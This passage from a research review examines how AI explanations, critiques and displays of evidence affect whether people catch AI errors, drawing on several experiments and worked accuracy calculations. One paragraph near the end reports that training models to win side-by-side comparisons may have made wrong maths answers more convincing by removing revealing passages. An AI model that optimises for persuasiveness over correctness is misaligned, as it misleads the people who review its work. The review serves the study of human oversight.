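The left side is the share of all predictions that are wrong and draw an objection (valid objections), and the right side is the share that are correct but draw one anyway (false alarms). Following the critic improves accuracy only if more than half of its objections are valid.

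The table shows what happens with 100 predictions when the AI is right 80% of the time and the critic objects to 60% of the wrong ones:

| Share of correct predictions objected to (f) | Valid objections | False alarms | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| 0.15 | 12 | 12 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 12 | 16 | 76% |

The more accurate the AI is, the fewer false alarms it takes for a critic to lower the user's accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the critic in the first row lowers her accuracy from 95% to 88.5%, because in every 100 predictions it helps her catch three wrong ones but leads her to reject nine or ten correct ones. To break even, it could object to only about 3% of correct predictions. A critic that was useful with an older AI can therefore become harmful when a more accurate AI is introduced, even if the critic hasn't changed.

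These figures weight all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong prediction is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the condition becomes k·(1 − p)·h > p·f. With k = 5, an 80% accurate AI and h = 0.6, the critic could object to up to 75% of correct predictions and still be worth obeying. That may be reasonable for a security check on code, where a false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time but a missed bug could expose users' files.

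### When users weigh the objections

People don't obey every objection. Let v be the share of valid objections that lead the user to reject the prediction, and s the share of false alarms that do. If she accepts everything else, the critic changes her accuracy by

(1 − p)·h·v − p·f·s

If she follows good and bad objections equally often, v and s are equal, and following only some objections just makes the gain or loss smaller. A critic that would harm someone who always followed it still harms her, but less. Reading the objections helps her only if she can tell good ones from bad.

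The critic in the last row of the table lowers accuracy to 76% for a user who always obeys it. A user who follows 80% of its valid objections and 30% of its false alarms reaches 84.8%, slightly higher than the accuracy from always obeying the critic in the first row.

This becomes much harder when the system produces an objection to every prediction, as with the two-sided arguments that Si and colleagues tested. Then h and f are both 1, and readers can judge only by the quality of the objection. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, or about 3.5 correct verdicts for every wrong one. To do better than copying it, readers would have had to reject wrong verdicts at more than about 3.5 times the rate at which they rejected correct ones. They rejected 56% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the correct ones, only about twice the rate. None of the five groups was more accurate than GPT-3.5 alone.

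Copying the AI is a demanding standard, because most people in these experiments rejected some correct answers before they saw any objection. A designer may care more about whether objections improve on what users already do, which again depends on how often the AI is right. Given the falls of 21 and 14 points, the two-sided arguments would beat the one-sided explanation only if the AI were right less than about 60% of the time. For the system that Tian and colleagues tested, the limit is about 62% at most. Both are close to the 64% at which the for-and-against text and the justification did equally well in the false-trust experiment. All three estimates are uncertain, and people would probably react differently to objections from an AI they knew to be less accurate.

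The reviewers who worked with CriticGPT had better conditions for weighing objections. They knew Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically took most of an hour. They often deleted the critic's comments but added their own less often, so they may have been better at removing false alarms than at finding bugs the critic missed.

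## What happens when the prediction is partly correct?

The reviewers who worked with CriticGPT were handling partly correct answers, since a program with one bug is mostly right. They had to find the bad line and keep the rest. Most of the other experiments discussed so far scored each prediction as right or wrong, which lumps together different kinds of partial error. The start of the report described two kinds, answers with some wrong parts and right answers with faulty reasons. A third is the near miss, a single answer that is wrong but close to the truth.

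### Answers with several parts

Suppose the reporter asks the AI which of the town's library branches cut their opening hours last year. The AI lists branches A, B, C and D, but the branches that cut their hours were A, B and E. Accepting the whole list would mean printing two false claims, and rejecting it would mean losing two true ones, so the acceptance rates in the earlier accuracy formula have no clear meaning for this list. A researcher could count any imperfect list as wrong, but that would treat a list with one error in twenty entries the same as a list with no correct entries.

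Three scores from research on search engines give credit for the correct parts. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, which for the AI's list is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the true items that are on the list, here 2/3 = 0.67. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The AI's list has an F1 of 0.57. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so nobody can score well by listing every branch in town or by naming only the safest one. The table shows how the reporter's edits change the scores.

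| Reporter's edit | Final list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Strikes out C and D | A, B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Adds E | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strikes out B, C and D | A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Strikes out C and D, adds E | A, B, E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third edits have similar F1 scores but lead to very different stories. One leaves out a branch that cut its hours, and the other reports cuts at two branches that made none. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight. F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, is 0.91 for the reporter who struck out C and D and 0.65 for the one who added E. F2, which gives more weight to recall, reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.71 and 0.88.

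Researchers who report removals and additions separately avoid this problem. For removals, they can compare the share of wrong items that users strike out with the share of correct items they strike out. The difference again measures discrimination, this time item by item. Both shares matter. The reporter in the fourth row removed every error but also removed the correct item B, and her list scores lower than the one she started with.

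Additions need to be counted separately from removals because the AI hasn't offered E for the reporter to accept or reject. She has to supply it herself, from memory or another source. Explanations may also affect the two kinds of edit differently. A summary of the evidence for A, B, C and D is unlikely to mention E. A critique might include an objection to C, which would prompt a removal, or a note that the list omits a branch, which could prompt an addition. An experiment that reported only F1 could not show whether the explanation had led to removals or additions.

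### Near misses

When the AI gives a single answer that is nearly right, the user has no clearly wrong option to rule out. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors in the reporting of illegal online content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report this content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. The study used a copy of Facebook's reporting form for Germany, on which users choose from a long list of legal provisions.

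The 450 participants each went through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the assistance was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

The wrong assistance was either a near miss, an overbroad error or an out-of-scope error. For a post that incited hatred against a group, a near miss might be the provision on public incitement to crime. An overbroad error might be the provision on defamation of religions, which the team classed as related but too broad. An out-of-scope error might be the provision on forged data, which is unrelated to the post.

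The table shows how often people chose the right provision despite the wrong assistance. Sekwenz and colleagues published the rates for each error type only as a graph, so the first three rows are estimates based on their odds ratios and overall rates. These estimates don't account for differences between the legal cases.

| AI's error | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
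|---|---|---|
| Near miss | about 25% | about 75% |
| Overbroad | about 45% | about 80% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| All errors | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Near misses did the most harm. When people saw a single suggestion that was a near miss, only about one in four chose the right provision. The for-and-against display greatly reduced the harm from both near misses and overbroad errors, with no reliable difference between the two. Sekwenz and colleagues say that the display's advantage appeared for every error type, but their own statistical models put it close to zero for out-of-scope errors. Most people could already see that those suggestions were irrelevant, for example when a hateful post was labeled a forgery.

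When the AI was right, 86.7% of participants chose the right provision with the single suggestion and 82.0% with the arguments for and against. The difference was not statistically significant, though the team could not rule out a real loss of more than five points. If we take both sets of figures at face value, the single suggestion would be better only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold was around 60 to 64% in the earlier experiments on objections, so showing arguments for and against did unusually well here.

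The arguments may not explain the whole effect. The single suggestion was already highlighted, while people with the for-and-against display had to choose a provision themselves, and no group saw a highlighted provision together with arguments against it. The arguments were also uneven, since the team gave the wrong provision the strongest support and many of the others had only weak or placeholder text. Finally, the two illegal posts were variants of the same case. Because their order varied, some people got correct help with one variant before wrong help with the other, and may have remembered the right provision.

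Near misses also need a graded score. Sekwenz and colleagues scored each choice by its distance from the right answer: 0 for right, 1 for a near miss, 2 for related but wrong, and 3 for irrelevant. Distances were smaller with the for-and-against display, and the team concludes that the display kept people closer to the right answer even when they failed to correct the AI. But a group with more right answers has more zeros, so its distances will be smaller even if its wrong answers are just as far off. To support that conclusion, the team would have to compare the wrong answers alone.

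The for-and-against display helped people choose the right provision more often, but it did not help them explain why the provision applied. Two coders rated the reasons participants gave for their choices on four scales, including coverage of the legal elements and depth of reasoning, and the three groups did not differ reliably on any of them.

### Right answers with faulty reasons

Readers often fail to notice a bad argument for a right answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to judge one item each. Each item included a picture and short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as right if it matched the human label in the dataset, which is a weaker standard than matching a fact, such as one about library loans.

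GPT-4V generated the reasoning, and the team then introduced one flaw into most items. They created omissions by removing a sentence the verdict depended on and editing the text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by rewriting a sentence to conflict with an earlier one. They also invented plausible details that were in neither the picture nor the description. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

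| Planted flaw | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Agreement with right verdict | Agreement with wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Averaged over right and wrong verdicts, people missed 60.6% of omissions. When the verdict was right, they missed 69%. The question told them to look for errors, so they would probably notice fewer omissions in ordinary use. Omissions were also the most common flaw the team found in real reasoning from six AI models. They may be hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Park and colleagues add that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. The summary in the library example omitted the step from all loans to printed books.

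The team concludes from these results that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with the verdict, but the table allows another reading. People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even when the reasoning had no planted flaw. If we subtract the reports for reasoning without a planted flaw, the three flaws raised the rate of reported errors by 27, 51 and 47 points when the verdict was right, and by 21, 55 and 51 points when it was wrong. With roughly 100 people behind each figure, these increases are about the same. A right verdict made people less ready to say that something was wrong, but there is little sign that it made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

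Confident wording also reduced reports of errors. People reported an error in 40.5% of items when the reasoning used words like "definitely" and "obviously", in 47.0% with the original wording, and in 50.4% with words like "might" and "perhaps". These averages appear to include items with no planted flaw, so part of the drop may be in false reports. Agreement and trust hardly changed across the three wordings.

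Even when a user needs only the AI's verdict, an unnoticed flaw in the explanation can still do harm later, because people learn from explanations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people sort buildings by architectural style with no AI, with the AI's advice alone, with advice and correct explanations, or with advice and incorrect explanations. Participants later did the task without the AI.

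Incorrect explanations paired with correct advice made people perform worse while they were using the AI. Afterward, they were also worse at classifying buildings by themselves, and their reasoning was worse when they described how they told the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. The correct advice may make the problem worse, because a false rule looks reliable when it repeatedly accompanies right answers. Similarly, the reporter might conclude from a correct verdict that total loans are enough to answer questions about printed books, and then apply that rule to the next town's report without the AI.

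Earlier work suggested that novices are most at risk. Spitzer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on bird identification by Morrison and colleagues, who varied whether the AI's explanations were correct. Incorrect explanations misled people with no knowledge of birds and caused them to rely on the AI inappropriately. A novice may be seeing a rule about a bird's markings for the first time, and so can't check it against existing knowledge as an expert can.

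### Rejecting a right answer because a detail is wrong

In those cases, people accepted the wrong part because the rest was right. People can also reject the whole answer because one part is wrong, and the experiment by Park and colleagues found signs of this too. Average agreement with correct verdicts fell from 5.86 to 5.15 with an omission, and to around 4.6 or 4.7 with a contradiction or an invented detail, although the verdict itself was still correct. Agreement stayed above the middle of the scale on average, so people mostly became less sure of the verdict rather than rejecting it.

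A concept bottleneck model can give the right answer even when it gets a detail wrong. This type of AI first predicts which features a picture contains, then calculates its answer from those features alone. For example, a model that identifies birds might wrongly report a white throat but still name the right species because the other features outweigh the mistake. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed people such features next to the model's answer in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*

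In the bird experiment, 342 people each sorted ten photographs into two species of sparrow. The model was right about eight of them. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw which of six features the model had detected. The fourth could switch those features on or off and see whether the answer changed. When the model was right, people were right 74% of the time working alone, 85% with only the model's answer, and 90% and 89% in the two groups with features. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly.

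The team then checked whether wrong features made people less likely to follow correct answers. In the group that could only look at the features, each additional wrong feature multiplied the odds of following a correct answer by 0.72. That would lower a 90% chance of following it to about 87%. But the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the data are also consistent with no effect or an increase. In the group that could change the features, the estimate was 1.21, and the difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042). The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong features. The results suggest that wrong features can make people reject correct predictions and that letting people change the features may prevent this, but they establish neither.

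Changing features also let people dispute one part and keep the rest, which an accept-or-reject choice does not allow. They did so selectively, changing 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. In a parallel experiment with 363 people and possibly fraudulent emails, where features such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%.

In the bird task, accuracy was 88% on photographs where people changed at least one feature and 79% on the others. In the email task, accuracy was no higher when people changed features. People chose when to make changes, so the difference in the bird task may partly reflect which photographs they chose and which people made changes. About a third of the people who could change features never did so in either experiment.

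It can be reasonable to doubt an answer because its reasoning is flawed. How much to doubt it depends on how much more common flaws are in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and its reasoning has a real flaw in 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 28 will have flawed reasoning, of which 16 are right and 12 are wrong. A user who finds a flaw should then lower her estimate that the answer is right from 80% to 16/28, or about 57%. She has good reason to check further, but if she rejects every flawed answer, she will reject more right answers than wrong ones.

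The break-even calculation in the previous section counts an objection to a correct prediction as a false alarm, so it does not show that an accurate objection can also mislead users. In this example, a critic could describe all 16 flaws accurately and still lead the user to reject 16 right answers. A better critique would include whether the flaw changes the answer. For example, if the AI had used a figure from a neighbouring town, the critic could add that the correct figure leads to the same verdict. The reporter could then keep the verdict and leave the figure out of her story.

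None of these experiments compared a summary with a critique when a list was partly correct or when a right answer had faulty reasons. The closest, on illegal content, compared a one-sided rationale with arguments for and against, but it included neither kind of failure. Summaries and critiques may fail in opposite ways. A summary has to leave out steps, and missing steps are what readers notice least. A critique draws attention to details, including ones that don't affect the answer.

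A critic's value would also depend on what it is told to look for. Park and colleagues had AI models check the same kind of reasoning for flaws. The models caught 31% of the omissions when given a general instruction to find errors, and 79% when the instruction described the types of error. With either instruction, they also flagged about 20% of the reasoning that had no planted flaw. When told to look specifically for missing steps, they caught 90% of the omissions but flagged about half of the sound reasoning. The team did not show these criticisms to participants, so it is unknown whether they would help people find the missing step or just make them doubt a right answer.

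## Does it matter whether the reader can check the explanation?

A missing step is hard to notice partly because there is nothing on the page to check. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their view, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

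Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

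Spelled out, the argument has three premises. An explanation exposes a wrong prediction only if:

- it contains something the reader can test;
- the test costs her less than solving the problem afresh;
- she makes the test.

Some checks don't expose a false verdict. In the library case, the reporter can look up the summary's figure of 610,000 loans and find it in the annual report, but the verdict is still false. The critique gives her a more useful check, because a single page of the report will show whether the total includes e-books. The complaint that library services like to publish flattering figures gives her nothing to look up. Even with the maze, a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no route exists, and an AI that answers "no" can't draw a route for the reader to check.

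*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also assumes that people weigh effort against benefits when deciding whether and how to check a prediction. They can do the task alone, or verify the AI's prediction with or without its explanation. If verifying with the explanation takes as much effort as the alternatives, the explanation should not reduce overreliance.

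A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let p again be the share of predictions that are correct, c the time a check takes, and S the time it takes to solve the problem. Assume that the check always separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer, and solves only the problems where the check fails, spends c + (1 − p)·S on average. That is less than the cost of solving everything if

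c < p·S

She could also accept every answer without a check. If each wrong answer costs her the equivalent of L in time, checking is better than blind acceptance only if

c < (1 − p)·(L − S)

Suppose the reporter needs an hour to settle a claim herself and would lose four hours to a published error. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she should be willing to spend up to 36 minutes on a check. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the limit is nine minutes. She therefore has less reason to check a more accurate AI's explanations, even if they are just as easy to check.

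Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, in which a person with AI does better than either alone. They judged that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 cases. People fell short of complementary performance in 21 of those, and in the other three, a prediction with a confidence score had produced it without any explanation. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation did enable verification, people always achieved complementary performance. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves when they could already see the experiments' results. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations before knowing the results.

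### Visual puzzles and logic problems

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested several of the same forms of support on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight options filled the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the other, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. Each group of 20 saw a different display, and the AI was wrong on four of the ten problems each student solved.

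The table shows how often people agreed with correct predictions, and how often they "recovered" from wrong ones by rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one. These rates can't give a discrimination score because both tasks had more than two options.

| Display | Puzzles: agreed / recovered | Puzzles: accuracy | LSAT: agreed / recovered | LSAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Graph only | 53.5% | 62.5% / 27.5% | 48.5% |
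| LLM explanation | 84.2% / 16.2% | 57.0% | 89.2% / 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 75.8% / 37.5% | 60.5% | 55.0% / 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Heat map of the image | Graph only | 55.0% | No such group | No such group |
| Expert explanation | No such group | No such group | 68.3% / 36.2% | 55.5% |

On the puzzles, people with LLM explanations recovered 13 out of 80 times, compared with 30 out of 80 for people who saw the model's probability for each option. The difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only 20 people. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the displays that included an AI prediction, although people with any of these displays did much better than people without AI, who solved 24.6% of the puzzles.

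The LSAT result is stronger. People with LLM explanations were significantly more accurate than the other groups, and their accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. The evidence on recovery is weaker because Cohen and colleagues report an overall test but no tests between pairs of groups. The statistic for that overall test, 22.30, is also identical to the one for accuracy, so one may be a copying error.

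The paper's first version drew bolder conclusions. According to its abstract, explanations on the puzzles substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from errors, and displays of uncertainty led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. Part of the support for these claims came from an overall test that included people without AI and a policy the team had calculated from existing answers. Such a test can be significant simply because people do better with AI help than without it. The current version, whose interaction test was described earlier, has a more cautious title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. It reports that the probabilities were strongest on the puzzles only descriptively, and it concludes that no single form of support was consistently best.

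The contrast between the tasks seems to support the verifiability argument. A reader can compare a sentence about an LSAT argument with the argument, but she has to translate a sentence about a puzzle into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this translation adds mental effort, which would make the explanation harder to check.

But the two experiments also used different models and prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, sometimes with help counting the shapes, and was prompted to give three or four lines of logic behind the best choice. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions and was prompted to write one or two sentences on every answer option. LSAT readers therefore had more to check because of the explanation's format rather than the kind of task: if they doubted the AI's choice, they could compare it with the alternatives.

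The puzzle groups saw different wrong predictions. Those shown with LLM explanations came from Claude, and those shown with probabilities came from a specialised image model. Some of the difference in recovery may therefore come from the difficulty of the puzzles each model got wrong.

The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld had classed as one where explanations did not enable verification. If LLM explanations of similar questions do enable it, verifiability must depend on the particular explanation as well as the task. That is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because a researcher can always decide after seeing the results that the explanations that helped were the verifiable ones.

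Probabilities give the reader little to check, but they may still help her notice that a prediction could be wrong. On the puzzles, the image model often spread its probability over several options, and the second most likely option may sometimes have been the right answer. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer, so showing probabilities was much less useful on those questions.

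In both experiments, participants' ratings were higher where their accuracy was higher. On a five-point scale, the puzzle solvers gave their highest trust ratings to probabilities (4.54, against 3.95 for LLM explanations) and also rated them clearer (4.42 against 3.50), though only the difference in clarity was significant. On the LSAT questions, LLM explanations scored higher than probabilities for both trust (4.45 against 4.00) and clarity (4.40 against 3.74). These results fit poorly with the claim in the first version that trust, confidence and perceived clarity are poor predictors of performance.

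A smaller experiment in the same paper, in which 27 people solved puzzles in stages, supports that claim better. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's prediction and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the prediction, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

### Evidence in place of reasons

If readers need something they can check, a designer could show them the source material without the AI's reasons. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences from real replies by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts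 of this output.

The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right about 60.5% of them, less often than people working alone. The most useful display showed only the search results and selected quotes, not the assistant's verdict. When that verdict was right, people were right 79.3% of the time with this evidence and 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Since each sentence was either accurate or not, these rates imply that the evidence raised discrimination, the gap between how often people's answers matched right verdicts and wrong ones, from about 33 to 43 points.

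Groups that saw both the assistant's reasoning and its verdicts reached 84% to 86% accuracy when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Another group saw a debate between two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped nor harmed people significantly, perhaps because it had twice as much text as the next longest display and they ignored it.

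Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant could find sound evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. A reader who saw only the quotes could then draw the right conclusion herself.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence ones. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate. This fits the premise about effort, since someone who has learned to find good evidence quickly saves little effort when an AI finds it.

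Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source material with explanations more directly. They had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the team had told the model GPT-OSS:20B to produce plausible errors.

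The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, we can work out the first three columns below from these two figures.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 90.9% | 26.3% | 64.6 | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84.1% | 19.3% | 64.8 | 83.1% | 33.0 |
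| LLM explanation | 98.1% | 59.5% | 38.6 | 80.8% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanation made people far worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They accepted three times as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs, but they also accepted nearly all the correct ones, which offset most of the loss in overall accuracy. If these acceptance rates held for other AIs, readers of the explanation would be more accurate than readers of the paragraphs whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

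People given explanations also trusted the AI behind the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article and 4.3 for those given the paragraphs. They did not trust the supporting information itself more than the other groups did.

In this experiment, people who read the explanation could not open the article, so they could test the explanation only for internal consistency and plausibility. They also read instructions saying that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the model was prompted to justify the answer, although it sometimes disputed the answer anyway. Someone who believed the instructions had a fair reason to accept what looked like independent confirmation.

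The type of answer mattered too. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, which drew on more of the text, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, but not significantly so. Checking an answer against a short passage takes less effort, but the passage may leave out information the reader needs.

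In both experiments, readers may have done better with evidence because they had to decide for themselves, rather than because they could check it. The displays that misled people most also recommended an answer, whereas the quotes and paragraphs did not. Irons and colleagues favour this explanation, citing research on automation which suggests that people lose track of a task when a machine makes the decision for them, but less so when it only gathers information. Jain and colleagues' results also fit, since reasoning without a verdict did not significantly lower accuracy when the assistant was wrong. The people in Si and colleagues' experiment who did well with Wikipedia paragraphs had also seen no verdict.

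In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, all 208 participants saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the influence of the verdict is easier to separate from that of the evidence. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
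| None (verdict and certainty only) | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanation type had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's predictions, right or wrong. So when people have evidence at hand, they can see a verdict and reasons for it without a large rise in overreliance. A small rise is still possible, because the four-point difference between giving reasons for the verdict and giving no explanation has a margin of error of about ±8 points, even if every judgment is independent. Participants could also easily avoid a decision by choosing "do more research", since they didn't have to do the research.

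The last column shows that people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, so the explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking it was supposed to support. They did no worse in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and the team had edited them for quality. A summary that omitted the decisive passage could do more harm.

### New information or better wording?

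Rewriting an explanation may not help if the new version gives readers nothing more to test. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths and factual questions in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They rewrote explanations in a different style, or changed the wording to match how likely the answer was to be right. Neither change made it easier to judge whether the answer was correct. Two methods that added information from outside the original explanation did make it easier. For maths, the model compared its reasoning with its other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it used an external fact-check.

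This is the most direct support for the premise that an explanation must contain something testable, but the raters in these comparisons were language models. Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition-style maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, a difference well within the margin of error. They had passed a maths test to take part and could judge most answers without the reasoning, so reading it could save them little work.

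The same paper warns about training methods that teach a model to write the kind of answer that wins side-by-side comparisons. For one model on school maths problems, raters looked at wrong answers they had accepted when they saw no reasoning. Seeing the reasoning led them to reject 71.7% of these answers before such training, but only 60.2% afterwards. The training may have removed awkward passages that had revealed errors.

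### Do readers make the test?

In one experiment on response length, readers could easily check the explanation against the conclusion. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the team had changed the conclusion to the wrong one and left the analysis intact. A reader could catch the error by comparing the conclusion with the analysis, and the longest answer had only 150 words.

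Most people missed these errors most of the time. The team divided the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged them correctly:

| Length of the answer | Judged correctly when it was right | Judged correctly when it was wrong | 95% interval for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | 12.7% to 42.2% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 36.2% to 71.3% |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 16.9% to 49.1% |

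The advantage of medium-length answers is weak evidence for the verifiability argument. It fits the argument because a very short explanation contains little to test and a long one takes more effort to read, but the seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, leaving only two or three for each. The team also did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the medium-length answers may just have had more obvious contradictions.

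The low scores at every length could mean that people did not compare the conclusion with the analysis, or that they did but deferred to the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues found signs of both in the written comments. Some participants noticed that the answer switched at the end, while others trusted the steps but still deferred to the conclusion. Kim and colleagues' participants likewise agreed with most of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations. The argument therefore also depends on readers acting on the problems they find.

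People's accounts of their own habits are a poor guide to whether they check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Yet in Kim and colleagues' study, most participants never clicked a link to a source. Some of the selective checkers in the 2025 study said they looked further only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. The more convincing an explanation makes a wrong answer look, the less likely these readers are to check it.

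Convenience affects whether people check the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' study, the documents were one click away on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting information, so their results describe only people who had looked at it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logs whether people follow links or run their own searches. But a click log shows only that someone opened a page. The reporter could open the annual report, see the figure of 610,000 and close it without asking what the figure counts.

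The premise that readers carry out the test therefore has the least direct evidence of the three. The experiments on evidence moderately support the premise that readers need something testable, though the absence of a recommendation could explain much of the benefit. Reading times and the results with practised raters fit the premise about effort, but no experiment here varied the effort a check takes while keeping its content the same. Knowledge also affects how hard a check is. With the skin photographs, a lay person could see that a mole was asymmetric but could not judge what this meant.

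An experiment could test whether readers miss errors because they skip the check. Everyone would get the same summary and the same source, but half would have to compare the two on the relevant point before deciding. In the library case, those readers would first have to answer whether the total includes e-books. If they then rejected the false verdict far more often than the others, that would mean the summary was checkable and the others failed because they didn't check it.

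## Do people prefer the explanations that make them more accurate?

Experiments with known answers take time and money, so many teams instead ask users how helpful or trustworthy they found an explanation. That is a good substitute only if people like what helps them. Researchers have tested this in three ways, by asking:

- whether the type of explanation with the best ratings also gives the best accuracy;
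- whether individuals who trust the AI more are less accurate;
- whether people can say which type helps them find errors.

The answers can differ even within the same data. In the invented example below, three people read summaries and three read critiques. All six then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Least trusting reader | Middle reader | Most trusting reader | Average |
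|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | trust 3, accuracy 60% | trust 4, accuracy 55% | trust 5, accuracy 50% | trust 4, accuracy 55% |
| Critique | trust 5, accuracy 75% | trust 6, accuracy 70% | trust 7, accuracy 65% | trust 6, accuracy 70% |

Critiques had both higher trust ratings and higher accuracy, so a team that chose the more trusted type would also get the more accurate one. Within each group, however, the readers who trusted the AI more were less accurate. Pooling all six people hides this pattern and gives a positive correlation between trust and accuracy (+0.38). The example can't show whether people know what helps them, because each person saw only one type.

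### Does the best-rated type work best?

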